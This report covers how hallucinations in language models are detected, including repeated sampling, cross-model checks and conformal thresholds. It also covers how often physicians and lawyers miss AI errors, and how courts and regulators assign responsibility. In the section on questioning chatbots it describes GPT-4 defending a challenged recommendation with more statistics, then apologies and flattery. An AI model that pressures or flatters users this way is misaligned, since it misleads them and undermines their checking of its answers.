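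High agreement among a model's repeated answers can be a poor sign of accuracy, even in a strong model. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed experiments in which 53 people each sampled 50 answers per question. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and in 48% of those cases the majority answer was wrong. Samples from the smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed less often and were slightly more accurate. A smaller check on three Claude models, including Opus 4.7, also found overconfidence. Multiple-choice questions make agreement easier, and Ding found that part of the agreement came from the position of the options, so the 48% figure would not apply to open questions.

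The *Nature* experiment, which withheld an answer when two attempts disagreed, has the same blind spot.

### Checking with a second model

A second model can check an answer by searching for evidence or by relying on its own memory. Searching is more thorough. To check their labels, Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. Claude with web search caught 80.6% of the errors but also wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. Searching takes a lot of computation because one sentence can contain many claims, and each may need several searches and further model calls.

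A checker that relies on memory may share the first model's mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to make the same errors, so better checkers may not solve the problem.

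Shared errors seem less common in open answers, where there are many ways to be wrong. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions to which Qwen2.5 14B repeatedly gave the same wrong answer. In programming, the overlap depends on what the models invent. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) reports that 55% of the invented modules came from more than one model, but only 25% of the other inventions did.

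Disagreement between models can therefore expose some of the errors that repeated sampling misses. In tests on five small models, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, found that when a model's repeated answers agreed, other models' answers differed from them more often when they were wrong than when they were right. Tan and colleagues used a second model with less computation: it processed the answer once, and they trained a probe on its internal state. Combining this probe with one on the original model raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. A larger second model from a different family worked best.

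### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

Each of these methods produces a score, and someone still has to decide how much risk is too much. Conformal methods use labelled examples to set the threshold and give a mathematical guarantee about the result. Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues applied them to abstention in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024), where the confidence score is based on how similar the model judges its own sampled answers to be. The standard procedure works as follows:

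1. Collect n questions like those users will ask, and label the model's answer to each one right or wrong.
2. For each possible threshold, count the wrong answers that the system would still give. Call this number k.
3. Choose the least strict threshold for which (k + 1)/(n + 1) is no more than α, the highest acceptable error rate.

With 999 labelled questions and α = 2%, k can be at most 19. The extra 1 allows for the possibility that the next answer is wrong. The chance of giving a wrong answer to a new question from the same source is then at most 2%, averaged over the possible sets of labelled questions. This holds however poor the confidence score is, but the system will abstain more if the score is poor.

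The 2% is a share of all questions, not of the answers given, so a system that answered 100 of 1,000 questions and got 20 wrong would still meet the target.

For longer answers, Mohri and Hashimoto proposed in 2024 to remove doubtful claims and keep the rest. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) describes their method as splitting an answer into claims, giving each a risk score, and keeping only those at or below a threshold. Suppose a hospital has 99 labelled answers and wants 90% of filtered answers to contain no false claim. For each labelled answer, it finds the least strict threshold that removes every false claim. It then ranks these 99 thresholds from least to most strict and uses the 90th. A new answer from the same source is equally likely to fall into any of 100 places in this ranking, and the chosen threshold is strict enough for 90 of them. The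 probability that the filtered answer contains no false claim is therefore guaranteed to be at least 90%, and at most 91% if there are no ties.

An answer also counts as free of errors if the filter has removed all its claims. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) warns that a valid filter may keep too little to be useful, and that an average guarantee can hide weak protection for some groups. For example, 90% of a clinic's questions might concern common diseases and the rest rare ones. If 96% of the filtered answers about common diseases were free of errors, the clinic would reach its 90% target even if only 36% of those about rare diseases were free of errors.

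The guarantee also fails when the questions change, because the ranking argument works only if the new case could just as well have been one of the labelled ones. A law office that sets its threshold on federal contract cases has no guarantee for questions about state employment law. Changing the model can also break the guarantee. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) set thresholds using claims written by GPT-4 and applied them to claims from an open model. The share of error-free output could then fall below the target, especially when the target was strict.

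A conformal method also cannot detect errors that its underlying score misses. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time on 3% of all questions, those answers have the lowest possible semantic entropy, so a threshold on semantic entropy can bring the error rate below 3% only by withholding every answer.

### What 1,000 answers gain and lose

Suppose a system produces 1,000 answers, 50 of them false, and a detector flags 80% of the false answers and 10% of the true ones. If the system withholds every flagged answer, it holds back 40 false answers and 95 correct ones. Of the 865 answers it gives, 10 (1.2%) are false. Coverage falls from 100% to 86.5%.

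This detector's results are somewhat better than the best results for long answers. The table compares them with the LongFact results for Llama 3.3 70B, assuming that the rates for individual details also apply to whole answers. Each of the three detectors withholds 95 correct answers.

| Detector | False answers passed | Answers passed | Share of passed answers that are false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
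| None | 50 | 1,000 | 5.0% |
| Semantic entropy (catches 39%) | about 30 | about 885 | 3.4% |
| Stronger probe (catches 72%) | 14 | 869 | 1.6% |
| Example detector (catches 80%) | 10 | 865 | 1.2% |

The example detector withholds 95 correct answers to stop 40 false ones, or about 2.4 correct answers for each false one. It is therefore worth using if a false answer does more than 2.4 times as much harm as withholding a correct one. The ratio gets worse when errors are rarer, as it does for the graders that monitor released models. If 5 answers in 1,000 were false, the detector would withhold about 25 correct answers for each false one it stopped.

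In a clinic, this loss is easy to accept for a routine drug dose, because the doctor can look the dose up in a minute or so and a wrong dose can do far more harm than the delay. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* proposes semantic entropy as such a safety gate, to reduce risk rather than eliminate it, although the GPT-5.4 results suggest that a hospital should test the gate on its own model first. Withholding is harder to justify in an emergency, where a missing answer can also cause harm. It is also a poor choice for clinical notes, because silently deleting a correct sentence about an allergy creates a dangerous omission. Marking the sentence and leaving it in would be safer.

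A law office can accept many false alarms about citations, since a lawyer should open each cited case anyway. But if the system silently withholds a correct answer about a precedent that hurts the client, the lawyer may never learn that the precedent exists. In both settings, withholding answers is much more acceptable when the user can see that something is missing and has another way to find it.

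The 10 false answers that pass the detector are also likely to be those the model states most consistently. If a reader who used to catch 80% of the original 50 errors now trusts the detector and stops checking, 10 errors go unnoticed, the same number as before, and the office has lost 95 correct answers.

### Do readers understand hedged language?

A chatbot could add "probably" or "I think" to a doubtful answer instead of withholding it. This helps only if the wording reflects the model's uncertainty and the reader interprets it correctly. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reviews studies in which hedging words failed to track a model's internal confidence and did not always match what people expected them to mean. Models also rarely hedge. In an older study cited by *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), their stated confidence averaged 94%, regardless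 of the quality of their explanations.

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that people rely too much on overconfident models in more than one language. A specific warning, such as "I could not confirm this dose; check it before prescribing", would probably help readers more than the word "probably", because it tells them which part is doubtful and what to do about it. Clinics may have particular trouble getting such warnings from the model. Another study in the same review found that models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious.

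## What can human checking and professional rules achieve?

A warning helps only if the reader then checks the answer, and most rules for using AI at work assume that a qualified person will do so. In 2025 Biro and colleagues tested this assumption on 20 primary-care physicians. Each physician edited AI-written draft replies to 18 patient messages before "sending" them, and four of the drafts contained errors. On average the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, and only one physician corrected all four. According to epocrates, between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts went out unedited. Yet 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

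### How often professionals catch false output

A study of 20 physicians and four errors gives only a rough estimate, but other experiments also found that professionals miss many errors, even after training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group's reasoning scores averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the other group. Its first-choice diagnoses were right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group.

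If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, physicians in the flawed-advice group chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the other three (2 × 76.1 − 90.5). Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read a flawed recommendation was probably larger.

Citations might help, because they let a physician compare the answer with its source. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an answer from an AI system called CORA with the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their own. The session took an estimated 20–30 minutes. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, because the physicians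 corrected 110 wrong answers and changed only 23 right answers to wrong ones.

When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, the physician kept the right answer in 31 of 48 cases (65%). How often this happened depended heavily on whether the citations seemed to support CORA's answer.

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
| --- | --- | --- |
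| CORA right, physician wrong at first: physician corrected the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first: physician kept the answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

These physicians saw each passage with the relevant sentences highlighted and had to rate it before they could continue. Even so, a passage about the right disease or drug can look like support without establishing the answer. The 35% comes from only 23 decisions, and the team did not assign good and bad citations at random, so harder questions may explain part of the gap. Some of the corrections may also have come from thinking again, since the study had no group that reconsidered its answers without CORA.

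Results for medical images vary even more. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms beside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a much better result. Its model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and only 12 observations met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. Neither study used a chatbot, but they show that no single catch rate applies to all professionals.

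The closest evidence on legal work comes from a trial with students. Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, randomly assigned upper-level law students to work with OpenAI's o1-preview, with the retrieval tool Vincent AI, or without AI. The finished assignments from the o1-preview group still contained 11 hallucinations, according to vLex's *Ready for Primetime*, while Vincent AI did not add to the number that students produced without AI. vLex owns Vincent AI but did not fund the trial. The students may have removed other errors before they finished, so the count of 11 does not show what share of errors they caught.

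### Why attention weakens

Psychologists call uncritical acceptance of a machine's advice automation bias. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarizes a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who attribute it to the way people divide limited attention. If 5% of a model's answers are false, a reviewer reads 19 correct answers for every false one, and if the rate falls to 1%, the reviewer reads 99. Most checks then find nothing, so a busy person has good reason to spend the time on other work. The mammogram researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build this kind of trust.

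Fluent writing may make the problem worse, because readers often take assured language as a sign of knowledge. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that had tested it directly. There is better evidence that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to verify, as *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports. Reviewers also have more trouble noticing what a text leaves out. In one real exchange from Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug complained of constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the drug might require a change in diet. The physician instead asked whether she could be pregnant, a question that proofreading the draft would not have raised.

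Questioning a chatbot is a poor substitute for checking its answer against other sources. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study in which 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to choose which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. When they challenged its recommendation, GPT-4 typically kept the same conclusion and defended it with more statistics, then with apologies and flattery. Newer models may concede more readily, but a model that concedes too readily would also be a bad checker because it would abandon right answers as well.

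Warning users about errors has helped only in some cases. Scientific American reports an experiment in which Boston University researchers told students that ChatGPT often summarizes academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics. The students then checked its summaries more often, but not its mathematics. Some said they had already trusted its mathematical ability, and some blamed the time limit, which the researchers had set to imitate real deadlines.

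Making people more suspicious of everything is not a good solution. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians trusted some incorrect outputs and distrusted some correct ones. They made both mistakes less often with a system that used tools than with one that only reasoned.

Evidence from ordinary clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by physicians who had help from a chatbot called PreA with notes by physicians who did not. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, so the physicians were probably not copying the chatbot's assessments. The comparison does not show what they did when the chatbot was wrong.

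### When checking costs more than the tool saves

Reading a draft takes time even when the reader rejects it. At a large health system in New York City, 75 health professionals used only 19.4% of the AI drafts for patient messages, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). Suppose a clinician reads every draft and uses a share u of them. If each used draft saves s seconds and each unused one wastes r seconds, the average saving per message is

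u·s − (1 − u)·r.

If people use 20% of the drafts, each used draft has to save more than four times as long as it takes to read and reject an unused one. If rejecting a draft takes 15 seconds, each used draft must save more than a minute.

Measured time savings from AI-drafted patient messages are small. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per message, which the mental effort of reviewing drafts may offset. Tim Burdick, a family physician who worked on the Dartmouth study, says colleagues report saving about 25% of their time on short messages. For longer ones, he guesses that the benefit would be substantial only if physicians had to edit less than 30% of the text. The Dartmouth team analysed 146,000 conversations but has not yet measured how long editing takes.

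Careful review can be worth the time. *For the record*, a review of AI tools that write clinical notes, cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In simulations with newer tools, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft note. Speech recognition often produces words that make no sense in context, so its errors are probably easier to spot than a language model's.

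In randomized trials, language models have sped up some work and slowed down other work. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial in which physicians using GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer. In Schwarcz and colleagues' trial, law students using AI were 50% to 130% more productive on five of six tasks. Their work included checking, but the students using o1-preview still left errors in it, so some of the time saved may have come from checking too little.

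A check is worth making if it costs less than p × k × H, where p is the chance of an error, k is the share of errors the check catches, and H is the harm an uncaught error does. Suppose a lawyer needs an hour, worth $300, to open every case cited in a brief. If 5% of such briefs contain a false citation and the lawyer would catch 70% of these errors, the check is worth making when an uncaught false citation would do more than about $8,600 of harm.

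*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers now check AI-written briefs because the sanctions for a missed error outweigh the effort of checking. Fines alone are probably too small to have this effect. If courts penalized one in ten faulty briefs and the typical fine was $3,000, close to the median in the American cases, the expected fine would be $300 per faulty brief. Lawyers also risk professional discipline and a damaged reputation, but much of the harm falls on clients whose cases fail. Courts still caught hundreds of lawyers in 2026, so the existing penalties do not persuade everyone to check.

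### Why two checks may not be twice as good

Many organizations use both a human reviewer and software that flags doubtful answers. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 50 are false. The software misses 20% of the false answers, or 10. A reviewer working alone would miss 30%, or 15. The number of errors that get past both depends on how often the reviewer misses the same errors as the software.

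| Overlap between their misses | False answers that pass both | Share of the 1,000 answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0% |
| Independent | 3 | 0.3% |
| Reviewer misses everything the detector missed | 10 | 1% |

Multiplying the rates (5% × 20% × 30% = 0.3%) is correct only if the misses are independent. In the worst case, the reviewer catches none of the errors that the earlier check missed, even though the same reviewer working alone would have caught 35 of the 50 errors.

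Human reviewers will probably miss some of the same errors that automated detectors miss. Detectors do worst on false answers that a model repeats every time, and those answers probably look convincing to people too. A reviewer who reads only the passage that the model retrieved will also miss errors caused by a faulty search. If the passage comes from an overruled case, for example, it will support the wrong answer.

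Checks are less likely to miss the same errors when they use different sources of evidence. For a legal claim, the reviewer can read the full decision and look up its later history. For a clinical summary, the reviewer can check the original record or ask the patient. A second reviewer who reads the same summary without opening the record may catch few additional errors, however senior they are.

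Trials of physicians suggest that a person and a model working together do less well than two independent checks would. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 randomized trial in which AI improved physicians' diagnoses, but the physician and AI together were not automatically better than the AI alone. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study were also no more accurate than CORA alone. These results are only indirect evidence that physicians and models share blind spots, because a physician can fail to improve on the AI either by accepting its mistakes or by rejecting its right answers.

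*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a more direct test, in which 72 physicians received six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, calculated from the judgments of three models from different families. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the rating from that of the benchmark figure, but it supports giving reviewers evidence that the original model did not supply.

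### What the rules require

In July 2024 the American Bar Association issued Formal Opinion 512 on lawyers' use of generative AI. The opinion applies existing duties of competence, confidentiality, supervision and honesty toward the court. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task, and good experience with a legal product can justify less checking. This is practical advice, but a run of good results can also lead people to stop checking. The opinion is advisory, and state authorities enforce their own rules.

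The High Court of England and Wales was stricter in *Ayinde* in June 2025. It said that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them, as must lawyers who rely on research that someone else did with AI. In a case heard alongside *Ayinde*, a solicitor had relied on a client's research, and 18 of the 45 cited cases did not exist. The court warned that sanctions range from public criticism to contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, referral to the police. It also said that guidance alone was not enough and that managing partners and heads of chambers had to take practical measures.

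Some American judges require lawyers to disclose or certify their use of AI, as a judge in the Eastern District of Pennsylvania did in 2023. These orders vary from court to court, but lawyers in federal court already vouch for their filings by signing them, and Judge Castel relied on that rule in *Mata*. In *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*, a court fined a lawyer $5,000 because roughly half of the cases in a brief either did not exist or were falsely labeled as Seventh Circuit decisions, according to UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*.

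Disclosing AI use helps a judge decide which filings to examine, but it doesn't make the citations correct. A promise that every cited case exists also wouldn't cover false quotations or false statements of law, which are a growing part of the problem. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, quotes a federal appeals court's observation from February that the errors now often take these forms.

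In medicine, many of the rules depend on whether the software counts as a medical device. The US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. In the CORA experiment, physicians who reviewed the basis still gave up correct answers, which shows a weakness in this approach. In its 2025 guidance on AI scribes, NHS England tells clinicians to review the output before acting on it and says that products that use generative AI to summarize consultations are likely to be medical devices.

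The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that build high-risk systems. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the company must state in the instructions, and Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system and remain aware of automation bias. Neither article sets a maximum error rate. Both were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, which Cooley says took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for safety components in products that EU safety law already covers. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes legal research tools for judges but not for lawyers.

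### Who should answer for a false statement?

Most of these rules put the risk on the professional who signs. Clients and patients then know whom to hold responsible, and the signer can check the original case or medical record. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) argues that false legal output is a foreseeable engineering risk rather than a random glitch. By that reasoning, neither the lawyer nor the company that built the tool can easily claim to be surprised by it.

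A German court applied that kind of responsibility to a developer, Google. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had falsely linked two Munich publishers to fraud schemes and subscription traps. On 28 May 2026, the Munich Regional Court issued a temporary injunction that bars Google from repeating the claims. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that German courts usually hold a search engine liable for other people's pages only after someone has notified it of an obvious violation. The Munich court treated the overviews as Google's own content because they contained new statements that were not in the linked pages, and it therefore held the company directly liable.

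The court also rejected the defence that users can check the answer themselves, because the overview reads as complete and carried no visible warning. Google repeated that argument after the ruling, saying "people can dig deeper and verify" (The Decoder, 2026). The decision was not final when the court issued it, according to Newswav's *German court finds Google liable for false AI answers in landmark case*. Courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm have reached similar conclusions under other German laws, and the Hamm case can go to the Federal Court of Justice.

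Vetrugno concludes that any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public is responsible for the system's output. On that reading, a hospital would be responsible for its patient chatbot's output even if another company had built the model. But the Munich publishers had not chosen to use AI Overviews and could not have stopped the false claims by checking them, whereas a lawyer who files a chatbot's invented case chose the tool and had a duty to check. The ruling therefore does not settle whether that lawyer, or the client, could recover a loss from the developer.

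There is a strong case for holding the deploying firm more responsible than it usually is, because it chooses the tool, sets the workload and decides how much time reviewers get. If an employer gives a doctor 30 seconds to check each draft, punishing the doctor for a missed error will do little to prevent the next one. But holding only the firm liable would give the developer less reason to reduce errors, and users might stop checking if only the developer were liable.

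A sensible rule would hold each party responsible for what it can control. The signer would answer for skipping a feasible check, the firm for making proper checks impractical, and the developer for avoidable defects and misleading claims about accuracy. Courts would still have to decide which errors were avoidable, which will be difficult as long as every model makes errors.

### Matching the check to the stakes

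The right check depends on how much harm an error could do and whether anyone would notice it in time. The pairings below are based on judgment, because no trial has compared complete policies of this kind.

| Task | When an error would probably surface | Suitable check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ideas for a talk | While the author develops them | Ordinary reading |
| Reply to a routine patient message | Possibly after the patient has acted | A clinician compares the draft with the record, and the clinic audits a sample |
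| Court filing | After the opponent or judge has read it | A lawyer opens every cited source and compares it with the claim |
| Drug dose in an emergency | Too late | No language model; staff use an approved protocol |

Some indirect evidence supports limiting the tasks for which professionals may use AI. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* summarizes a randomized trial in which about 100 law students had 20 minutes at the end to revise a memo with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In many cases the revision made the memo slightly worse. In an earlier task, which allowed up to 75 minutes, students who used AI from the start wrote better memos than those without it. The researchers advise lawyers not to use AI when they are tired or under artificially tight deadlines.

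*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports experimental evidence that software that withholds uncertain output reduces the harm from automation bias overall but increases false negatives, in which people miss something that is present. A clinic that screens for a dangerous disease might reasonably decide against such software because of the additional missed cases.

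Checkers who open every cited source catch invented cases more reliably than misdescribed ones. They should instead be told to find the exact sentence that establishes the claim, and to reject the claim if there isn't one. Chanda and colleagues suggest testing designs that require an explicit check before a physician changes an answer. Some people lack access to the sources. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* proposes that courts provide free access to all case reports, so that people without lawyers can check what a chatbot tells them.

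The case for sampled audits is statistical and does not rest on evidence that they reduce harm. If 0.3% of answers are still false after two checks, an audit of 300 answers will find no errors about 41% of the time (0.997³⁰⁰). A firm can learn more quickly by planting known errors in drafts, as Biro and colleagues did, and counting how many its reviewers catch. It must remove any planted errors the reviewers miss before anyone acts on them.

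Incident reports can reveal errors that a small audit misses, but they depend on staff admitting mistakes. Aviation and medicine have long used such reports, and the case for using them for AI errors rests mostly on analogy with those fields. A firm that punishes every reported mistake will probably receive fewer reports, but if it never punishes anyone, careless staff have little reason to check. One compromise is to protect people who report an error promptly and penalize only those who skip required checks or hide what happened.
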